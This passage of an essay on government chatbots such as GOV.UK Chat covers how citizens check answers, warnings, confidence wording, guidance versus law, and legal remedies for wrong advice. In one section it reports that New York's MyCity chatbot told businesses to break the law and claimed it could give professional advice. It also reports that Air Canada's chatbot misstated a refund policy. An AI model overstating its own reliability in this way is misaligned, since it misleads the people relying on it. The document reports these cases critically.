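A source can help a reader reject a wrong answer only if the page contains something that conflicts with the answer and the reader finds it. Short excerpts make it easier to find. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found a preference for excerpts over bare links, because an excerpt shows which part of the source the answer relies on. *HANSEL* (2026) reports a similar benefit for people checking the work of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. People who could inspect evidence views reached correct judgements faster and with less effort than people who often had to repeat the agent's steps in a browser.

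But a short passage can leave out something important. Irons and colleagues chose the paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer. A passage chosen this way for "You have 60 days to apply" would probably include the general limit, but it could miss a rule for carers further down the page. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the full article were somewhat more accurate than people with three paragraphs, though the difference could be due to chance. GOV.UK Chat could show the whole section that the model received, with a link to the rest of the page.

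Highlighting helps people check answers faster, but it also directs their attention. In *HoT* (2025), a language model tagged the facts in a question and in its own answer, and software highlighted them. People judged an answer in 47 seconds with highlights and 62 seconds without. Highlights also helped them judge correct answers more accurately, but *HoT* links its results to evidence that misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers. If the model highlighted "Apply within 60 days" on the grant page but not "carers have 90 days", a carer might stop reading before reaching the deadline that applies to them.

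Prior knowledge also helps people reject wrong answers. Someone who knows that a Go board has 19 lines on each side can spot a wrong assumption without opening a source. A carer who has heard that carers get longer knows what to look for on the grant page. But people tend to ask a chatbot about rules they don't know, so many will lack this knowledge.

### People who can't easily check

These experiments mostly tested people who were well placed to check answers. Warren and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for the fact-checking study, and more than half had a university degree. Kim and colleagues required participants to have completed at least 100 tasks on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Yet even Prolific participants struggled to evaluate online information in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), which gave them medical questions with a wrong AI-written summary.

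Checking sources takes time that some people don't have. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on a source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't, and a slow reader would need longer. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would probably skip the sources when in a rush. Someone with low literacy may be able to read the chatbot's short answer but not the linked page, so the people who gain most from the answer may be the least able to check it.

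Someone reading in a second language may face the same problem. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) studied how people use imperfect translations, comparing those who knew both languages with those who didn't. The people who couldn't read the original relied too much on the translation because they had no way to judge it and didn't know what else to do, not because they were confident in it. A citizen who reads the chatbot's answer in translation and can't read the linked English page would be in much the same position, even if the link is accurate.

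## Official branding and accuracy warnings

Theta, the fictional chatbot in the 308-person reliance experiment, had no reputation that could influence participants. GOV.UK Chat shares its name with a website that more than 11 million people visited every week in late 2024, according to the Government Digital Service. Someone who has relied on that website for years may trust the chatbot before reading its answer.

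### Why some users thought it couldn't be wrong

In its first tests, the Government Digital Service (GDS) found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. By November 2024, GDS had identified three mistaken beliefs. Some users thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question incorrectly. Some thought answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others expected to spot any inaccuracy themselves.

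Badly asked questions do seem to cause some errors. In the first tests, GDS saw a few cases of hallucination (false information presented as fact), mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. But a carer can ask a clear question and still get an answer that leaves out the 90 days. The chatbot can also misreport the grant page on GOV.UK when the page itself is right. Users may not spot these errors, since participants in the reliance experiment accepted most of Theta's wrong answers, even when they had sources to check.

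GDS also tested which parts of the design affected trust, partly by showing people deliberately provocative versions with different logos and styles. Users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. They followed links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and GDS concluded that the linked pages had become "a marker of credibility and trustworthiness". GDS doesn't report how many people held these views, or whether the crown made anyone more likely to accept a wrong answer.

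### A new look and a slower introduction

GDS made the web version of the chatbot look different from the rest of GOV.UK, with an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". The designers avoided images of magic and robots, which they thought could obscure how the technology works.

GDS first put a short warning on the start page, then tried a separate "before you start" page, and found neither effective enough. It replaced them with a series of messages in the chat, timed so that people could read each one before the next appeared. Users then chose between "I understand" and "tell me more". GDS used the messages to explain hallucination and training data and to warn that the chatbot could present wrong information confidently, and described these as limitations of all generative AI. Below the answer, a "check this answer" feature gave links people could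 use to check the facts before acting.

After these changes, just under 80% of the people in GDS's research understood that the chatbot's answers could be wrong. GDS says this was much higher than before, but it had worded the earlier question slightly differently, which may explain some of the increase. It doesn't give the earlier figure or the number of participants. Understanding the general risk is also easier than doubting a particular answer, so a carer who agrees that AI makes mistakes can still believe the answer "60 days".

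For the app, the Government Digital Service (GDS) cut the introduction to three messages, one per screen, covering what the chatbot is for, the need to check its answers, and how GDS uses conversation data. GDS also removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages to save space and applied the new GOV.UK brand, aiming for a design that was distinct but still recognisably GOV.UK. GDS has not published a figure for how many app users understand the shorter warning. A fuller explanation of hallucination remains on the help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*.

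In a comment on GDS's 2024 post, someone from Wirral Council objected to the whole approach and asked why GOV.UK would risk its credibility on a tool that needed so much explaining. GDS replied that accuracy had been improving and that a public trial would help it find and fix the remaining limitations. That is a reasonable argument for a trial with clear warnings, but a weaker one for relying on warnings once the service is widely available, unless the warnings change what people do.

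### Satisfaction, and a missing figure

The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users who answered a follow-up survey found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The app study's list of methods gives 45 survey responses, which is consistent with those percentages (33 and 29 people). With so few responses, the true share of satisfied users could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%, even if respondents were typical of the 641 testers. The first pilot's survey had 157 responses and similar results, with nearly 70% finding the answers useful and just under 65% satisfied.

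These figures can't show whether people trusted the right answers. Someone who quickly gets a clear answer with the wrong deadline may be satisfied until they miss the real one.

GDS has not published how often people open the links. In its trial results, the Canada.ca Experience Office reports how often people clicked the banners inviting them to try AI Answers, but not how often they clicked the link under an answer.

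### Experiments on government chatbots

People seem to prefer a government's own chatbot. The Government of Canada (2025) showed screenshots of three AI chats to 1,513 Canadian visitors to its website and asked which chat they would trust most. A custom Canada.ca chat got 47% of the votes, Google's got 20% and Bing's got 10%, while 23% trusted them all equally. But people already using a government website may be more inclined to trust the government. The screenshots also differed in more than branding. The Canada.ca mock-up asked when the person had applied for their passport and linked to a page for checking the application, while the Bing screenshot didn't display its source link at the top.

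The same study tested labels on AI-written text. When people compared a text with and without their preferred label, 68% trusted the labelled version more. At least one of the labels included a statement that experts had reviewed and modified the text, so the added trust may not come from admitting the use of AI. A chatbot that answers within seconds can't truthfully use that label, because no expert has read the answer.

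People who trust a government don't necessarily intend to use its chatbot. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and report that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI. But in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) found no relationship in Estonia between trust in government and people's intention to use public-sector chatbots. Perceived usefulness and trust in technology mattered more. In an online survey experiment in Japan, people expected to trust a government chatbot less on support for parents than on sorting household waste. They trusted it more when told that its purpose was to give faster or more consistent replies. The Estonian and Japanese studies both asked about chatbots that people hadn't used, so they provide little evidence of how people treat an answer once they have it.

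*AI chatbots in public services* (2024), by the British research company the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), describes a November 2023 experiment in which about 5,000 British adults used government web pages to answer questions about a rent increase and a child's health. Some had only the page, and others also had one of four working chatbots. Two of the chatbots filled the top of the page and differed mainly in their first message. In one version, this message explained how the chatbot worked and warned about the limitations of its advice.

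| | No chatbot | Full-width chatbot | Full-width chatbot with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that AI is trustworthy | 46% | 59% | 59% |
| Found the information trustworthy | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Confident in their own answers | 78% | 76% | 75% |

The warning made almost no difference to any of these. Having a chatbot raised trust in AI by 13 percentage points, with or without a warning. BIT suggests that a government website may make the AI tool on it seem more valid, but the experiment did not test a chatbot on a private website for comparison. BIT's write-up also gives different figures for trust in AI, 63% with a chatbot and 56% without, an increase of 7 points.

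BIT's researchers reviewed the conversations and found that the chatbot wasn't giving inaccurate information, so they couldn't test whether the warning protected people from errors.

### General and targeted warnings

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found few direct studies, in real settings, of chatbots that people reasonably treat as giving information on an organisation's behalf. Most of the 18 studies they compare come from related settings, such as quizzes, AI search and simulated advice. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether they doubted or checked its answers. They describe the effect of a branded interface as "understudied", and this is the effect that matters most for GOV.UK Chat.

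General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one trial, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't significantly change whether they took its advice on a diagnosis. In another experiment, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. A third study gave 400 people a permanent disclaimer or one of two other prompts for caution. Each of the three reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

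A warning that appears with every answer can at best make people slightly more doubtful of all of them. That doubt can protect people from wrong answers, but it can also lead them to reject correct ones. In the quiz run by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better on questions the chatbot got right and worse on those it got wrong. If a chatbot is usually right, lowering trust in all its answers could lead people to reject more correct answers than wrong ones, though missing a deadline because of a wrong answer may do more harm than checking a correct one unnecessarily.

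Warnings about where a system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three kinds of task. The evidence is still thin, and none of the reviewed studies compared topics where errors are more likely with topics where they are less likely. It is therefore unclear whether people naturally check a benefits deadline more carefully than an office address.

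GDS already has some of the information it would need for a targeted warning. It knows that inaccurate answers often cover only part of a question, and it tells users on its help page that clearing old chats will make answers more accurate. In Canada's third trial, answers to follow-up questions were also slightly more likely to contain errors. Unlike "AI can make mistakes", a warning such as "Answers may leave out rules for particular groups, so check the page for exceptions" would tell a carer what to look for and give them a reason to read the second half of the line on the grant page.

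Publicity can weaken either kind of warning. Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable encourages people to treat its answers as already checked. Trendall reports that the government wanted GOV.UK Chat to provide "instant, clear and reliable answers". A citizen may see that promise before the screen that warns about mistakes. The review also cites research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because it seemed magical. This supports GDS's decision to avoid magical imagery.

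### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot could instead state how confident it is in each answer. For this to be useful, the stated confidence needs to be calibrated, which means that it matches how often the chatbot is right. Of the answers it calls 90% certain, nine in ten should be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

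error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It states 95% confidence in 80 of them, and 76 of those (95%) are correct. It states 90% confidence in the other 20, but only 14 of those (70%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A chatbot that got the same 90 answers right and stated 90% confidence every time would have an error of zero, but its stated confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

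Steyvers and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The internal confidence of three models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

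When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged its answers more accurately. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. A citizen with a link to the grant page is better placed, because if they doubt the answer they can check the rule.

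Wording can change what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested how different opening phrases affected how often people would rely on a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

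The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 responses, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between 4% and 96% is far too large for that.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller benefit in a more realistic task. The researchers asked 404 people medical questions and let them use any other sources. Answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance. The researchers had added the phrases to right and wrong answers alike, so the phrases didn't show which answers were wrong. They may have helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which makes general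 caution more useful than it would be with a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten.

A live service would need some measure of confidence in its answers, and a model's own wording is a poor one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that the confidence models state in words tends to be too high and that no single prompting method reliably corrects it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. Much of this research used GPT-4 or older models, and newer ones may do better.

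Even well-calibrated confidence could mislead the carer. The model might justifiably assign a 99% probability to the general limit being 60 days. If it then told the carer "I'm certain you have 60 days", it would accurately express its confidence in the general rule but make the carer less likely to look for the rule that applies to them.

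## Official guidance, the law and the right to reasons

Suppose GOV.UK Chat tells a carer that they have 90 days to apply, the linked grant page supports this, and tests show that the answer came from that page. The link still leads to guidance rather than the law. The regulations behind the invented grant might define a carer as someone who gives at least 20 hours of care a week. A person who gives ten hours would then have only 60 days, even if the page never mentioned hours.

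The chatbot can't easily take the citizen any further. It searches only GOV.UK, while the National Archives publishes UK legislation on a separate website.

### Simple pages about complicated law

Two American law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, coined the word "simplexity" for a common feature of official guidance. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) defines it as presenting clear and simple explanations of the law without highlighting its underlying complexity or changing the law to reduce it. Guidance may leave out exceptions, or give only the government's preferred reading of a law whose meaning is unsettled.

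Officials have good reasons to write this way. Most people couldn't use the US tax code to fill in a tax return, and American agencies must explain legal obligations in plain language. An earlier article by Blank and Osofsky, also called *Simplexity* (2017), found that the tax authority's plain-language explanations sometimes benefit taxpayers rather than the government.

Automated tools can make the simplification harder to notice, because a one-sentence answer after a few questions doesn't show the reader that other rules exist, as a long page of guidance would. For *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), Blank and Osofsky examined the automated guidance of every US federal agency between 2019 and 2023. They looked most closely at Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, and the Interactive Tax Assistant on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website.

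### From an answer to the statute

One of their examples concerns a chronically ill taxpayer who pays someone to help at home and wants to know whether the cost is a deductible medical expense. It can be followed from the answer back to the statute:

1. **The answer.** The Interactive Tax Assistant replies that household help is not deductible.
2. **The guidance.** Publication 502, the IRS's guide to medical expenses, gives the same rule under "Household Help". It then adds that some personal care services count if they are part of qualified long-term care.
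3. **The statute.** Section 213 of the tax code allows a deduction for medical care, including qualified long-term care services. Section 7702B defines these to include "maintenance or personal care services" that a chronically ill person needs under a plan of care from a licensed health care practitioner.

In 2011, the US Tax Court applied these sections to a woman with dementia and allowed a deduction for the cost of her carers at home. Wallace, in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government "Slop"*, a review of Blank and Osofsky's work, agrees that the statute and its history clearly allow such a deduction. The assistant's answer is wrong for this taxpayer, though it may be right for the vast majority.

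At the time of the research, the federal tools used AI only to interpret questions and choose among replies that officials had written. A chatbot that writes its own answers, as America.gov now does, could repeat the same error if it relied on the first sentence of the guidance. The answer "Household help is not deductible" would pass an entailment check against that sentence, and the link could be faithful.

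In this case, a taxpayer who opened Publication 502 and kept reading would find the exception. The statute matters more when the guidance omits the exception, because the reader can't find it by checking the linked page. In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2021) consider having the guidance include warnings and cross-references to the formal law. A cross-reference would help an adviser more than it would help most taxpayers, who would have to follow the rule from one section of the code to another and work out what "chronically ill" means in law. Wealthier people already pay someone to do this, which is why Blank and Osofsky worry about a two-tiered system.

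### Curated pages and the open web

Official guidance may simplify the law, but a chatbot that searches the whole web can cite much weaker sources. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. They tested Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the EU.

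A language model wrote 287 questions based on the public debate. The service, which uses Google's Gemini models, answered each question twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and once by searching the web. Five reviewers assessed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit. The reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, were paid social science students, from undergraduate to doctoral level, with a background in European affairs.

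Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, or 35%. They flagged web sources 110 times, 87 times as untrustworthy and 23 times as irrelevant. The most common objections were that a source was partisan or an opinion piece. In 15 comments, reviewers objected that the answer cited a secondary report when a primary source was available.

The 35% is a share of web answers, each of which cited nearly six sources on average. Reviewers flagged about 10% of all the citations, and most of the flags came from one person. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, which is too few to show how often they would agree.

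Reviewers flagged the curated articles in 16 of 262 answers (6%), but they could flag those articles only for being out of date, so the two percentages can't show how much more trustworthy the curated sources were. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so one might expect more than 6% of the answers to have an outdated source. The figure may be low partly because the service often declined to answer when the articles didn't cover the question.

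| Reviewers' assessments | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those, factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Of those, used relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Of those, publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The last three rows also compare different sets of questions, because the curated articles answered far fewer questions. Still, the results suggest that a curated collection works well on the questions it covers, and that its main weakness is limited coverage.

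Instructing the model to favour certain sources had little effect. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted websites to the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. GOV.UK Chat has a stronger safeguard because its index contains no partisan blogs to cite.

In the study by Einarsson and colleagues, answers with flagged sources scored slightly lower on all four criteria for fluency and fit with the question, for example 73% against 83% for reading well in Icelandic. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study may have been too small to detect a modest one. The data therefore support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that fluency and fit don't indicate whether an answer's sources are sound. A citizen would still be unwise to judge the sources by how well the answer reads.

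### Rights that depend on a decision

If a department refuses someone the invented grant, that person can often require it to explain why. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts often require reasons as a matter of fairness. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. These duties apply to decisions, and a chatbot that only describes the rules doesn't make one. The main rights to an explanation of automated systems also apply only to decisions.

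| Law | When it applies | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved; usually human review | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | A decision with such effects had no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human review and a chance to contest it | New Articles 22A to 22D in force since February 2026 |
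| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with such effects on a high-risk AI system | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since August 2026, but most high-risk rules don't yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A person interacts directly with an AI system | Notice that it is AI, unless this is obvious | Applies since August 2026 |

The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles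 actually applied to their data. A complex formula wouldn't meet that standard, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might.

This is a right to a causal explanation, not just a justification. If an automated system refused a grant application, a link to the eligibility rules wouldn't be enough. An explanation such as "You would have qualified if our records had listed you as a carer" would come much closer to what the Court described.

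Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules let organisations automate more kinds of significant decisions but keep tighter limits on using sensitive data such as health records. UK courts may take account of C-203/22 but don't have to follow it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect: it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text as of July 2026, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems intended to help public authorities assess eligibility for essential benefits. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that restricting the right to Annex III systems may limit its practical effect.

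It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (updated October 2025). An amending regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86. However, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and Section 1 contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86.

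Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it also covers ordinary chatbots, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out. It also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. It doesn't require a chatbot to cite sources, and it gives the citizen no right to ask why they got a particular answer.

### The person who never applies

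Suppose a carer asks about the invented grant on day 70, and the chatbot wrongly replies, "The limit is 60 days, so you are no longer eligible." The carer believes it and doesn't apply. If they had applied and an officer had refused them for being late, they would have had a decision to challenge and probably a right to reasons. Because they never applied, they lose the same money but have neither.

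The carer could argue that the chatbot's reply was an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can count as a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when choosing whether to offer a contract. The carer relied completely on the chatbot's reply, and it had a serious effect.

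The argument against is stronger. In the SCHUFA case, another organisation acted on the score, and the customer couldn't stop it. Here the carer remained free to apply, and no official would have had to follow what the chatbot wrote. A claim under Article 86 would face a similar problem, even if the rules for high-risk systems already applied. Annex III covers systems *intended* to evaluate eligibility, and a government could argue that it intended the chatbot only to provide information.

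In the appeals and review section of its transparency record for GOV.UK Chat, Britain's DSIT states that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions and only summarises guidance. That fairly describes the design. But GDS promotes the chatbot as giving personalised answers, and an answer that applies the rules to one person's circumstances can influence what they do as much as a refusal letter.

How a government describes its systems can affect whether people think to challenge them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries in Canada's federal register of AI systems and argues that the register presents AI as reliable tools rather than as decision-making that people can contest. Most of the systems are for internal use, so the finding isn't mainly about chatbots, but labelling a chatbot "information only" could also make people less likely to think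 of challenging it.

The law has dealt with wrong advice before, when it came from people. The regulations for older British benefits such as Income Support allowed someone to claim up to three months late if a department official had led them to believe that a claim would fail. Universal Credit replaced those benefits, and its list of accepted reasons for a late claim doesn't include wrong advice. A government could restore such a rule and extend it to chatbots without deciding whether a chatbot's answer counts as a decision.

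The carer would also need evidence. Article 15 of the UK GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data whether or not anyone has made a decision about them, so the carer could ask for the conversation, provided GDS can link it to them. But according to DSIT's record, GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so someone who discovers the mistake two years later may have no evidence.

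### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of its MyCity project. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, the news site The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY reported that following some of the chatbot's answers would lead businesses to break the law.

New York City's AI chatbot told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) explains that all three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions on vouchers.

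The chatbot provided links, and a city spokesperson defended it by telling reporters that the site encouraged users to double-check responses against them, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. After the investigation, the city made its warning more prominent and told users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

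The Markup's follow-up report doesn't describe the linked pages, so it can't show whether a business owner who opened them would have found the right rule. If the city's pages were correct, the links gave careful users a way to catch the error. Experiments suggest that many users would have missed it anyway, because people rarely check.

The city left the chatbot online, as Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (2024), and then-mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the questions it would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

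### Who pays for wrong advice

Shortly before the investigation came out, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned a dispute over an Air Canada chatbot. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, meaning that a government must not lose people's trust in that way. In the United States, it is also much harder to make the government pay in such a dispute than to make a company pay.

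In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused the refund.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but this didn't protect Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

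Blanchard and colleagues take the case as a sign that warning users of possible errors gives organisations only limited protection. The case is weak evidence for this, because the dispute was about a correct page elsewhere on the site, not a warning that the chatbot could be wrong. The tribunal's decision also doesn't bind other courts, and the defendant was a private company.

The leading American case on wrong advice from a government is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing it. A Navy employee told him the old rule, which Congress had changed several years earlier, and gave him an outdated form that repeated it. Richmond took on extra work and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

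The Supreme Court held that Richmond couldn't recover the money. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only what Congress has authorised, and an official's mistake can't change that. Richmond bore the loss even though an official document supported the advice and the employee may well have relied on it. The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in a case that didn't involve public money. A claim like Moffatt's would probably fail too, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes misrepresentation. *Richmond* concerned federal money, so it wouldn't directly settle a claim against New York City.

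English courts sometimes hold a public body to what it has told someone, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. The statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", in the words of a 1989 tax case, and the person must have disclosed the relevant facts. In 1999, the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could live in a particular care home for life. Courts generally can't use the doctrine to make a public body do something that a statute forbids.

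A chatbot's answer would be a poor basis for such a claim. A court might treat the reminder to check every answer as a relevant qualification, and a citizen who hadn't fully described their circumstances would have an even weaker case. More importantly, the doctrine helps people whom an official has told they are entitled to more than the rules give them. Someone wrongly told that they had 90 days could argue that the department should accept a late application. The carer wrongly told that they had 60 days was already entitled to 90, so holding the department to the chatbot's answer wouldn't help them.

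That carer would have to claim compensation for negligent advice, which is difficult. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established such claims in English law, but the claimant lost because the bank that gave the advice had disclaimed responsibility for it. A court can now disregard an unreasonable disclaimer, but the carer would still have to prove that GDS had taken on responsibility for the answer. A complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman would be cheaper. The Ombudsman can investigate misleading official advice and recommend a payment, but can't order one.

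Wallace reports that Blank and Osofsky want to make automated guidance binding on American agencies and protect taxpayers who rely on it from penalties. At present, people may be unable to challenge a misleading answer in court, because it may not count as a "final agency action". The proposals would help a taxpayer who claimed a deduction that the Interactive Tax Assistant had wrongly allowed, but would do little for the chronically ill taxpayer in Blank and Osofsky's example, who paid too much tax and so owes no penalty. That person needs to discover the mistake and claim a refund, normally within three years of filing the return.

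## What a public service can truthfully tell the citizen

A citizen who relies on a wrong answer may have no legal remedy, so what the service says about its answers matters. A heading such as "Pages used to create this answer" is itself a short explanation, and it can mislead people even if it is true.

An honest explanation must be true and must not lead a normal reader to a false belief. A normal reader is someone who wants to know about the grant, knows little about how chatbots work and reads quickly. EU consumer law sets a similar standard for companies, under which a factually correct statement can still be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer.

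### What a true statement can imply

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how true statements can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is relevant, gives enough information and has evidence for what they say. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, though the passer-by never said so. Grice called this unstated message an implicature. A speaker can cancel it by adding, for example, "but it may be closed".

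A citizen who reads "You have 60 days to apply" will assume that the service would have mentioned any exception that might apply to them. Adding "or 90 if you're a carer" keeps carers from concluding that they have only 60 days. A link under the answer also implies that someone has checked that the page and the answer agree.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A service might also reassure people with an explanation that contains no information. The best-known evidence is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Researchers approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. They gave no reason, said they were in a rush, or gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed.

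| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason made no difference when the favour was large, although people often cite the study as proof that any "because" will do. Each figure for the small favour comes from only 15 or 16 people. A statistics blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), combines both sizes of favour and finds that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), didn't reproduce the result. In one of its experiments, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the content.

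Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested empty explanations in an app (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. In the group that got no explanation, nobody chose salad. Four out of ten chose it when the app said its recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm", as did four out of ten who got a real explanation. Most trust ratings were also higher with either kind of explanation than with none. With groups this small, these differences could be due to chance.

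But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer of them followed the AI's advice when it came with a bogus explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that weak explanations led people to underestimate a system's accuracy. Empty explanations therefore don't reliably persuade people, but a service can't assume they are harmless. "This answer is based on official guidance" is close to empty, because the service could put it under every answer, right or wrong.

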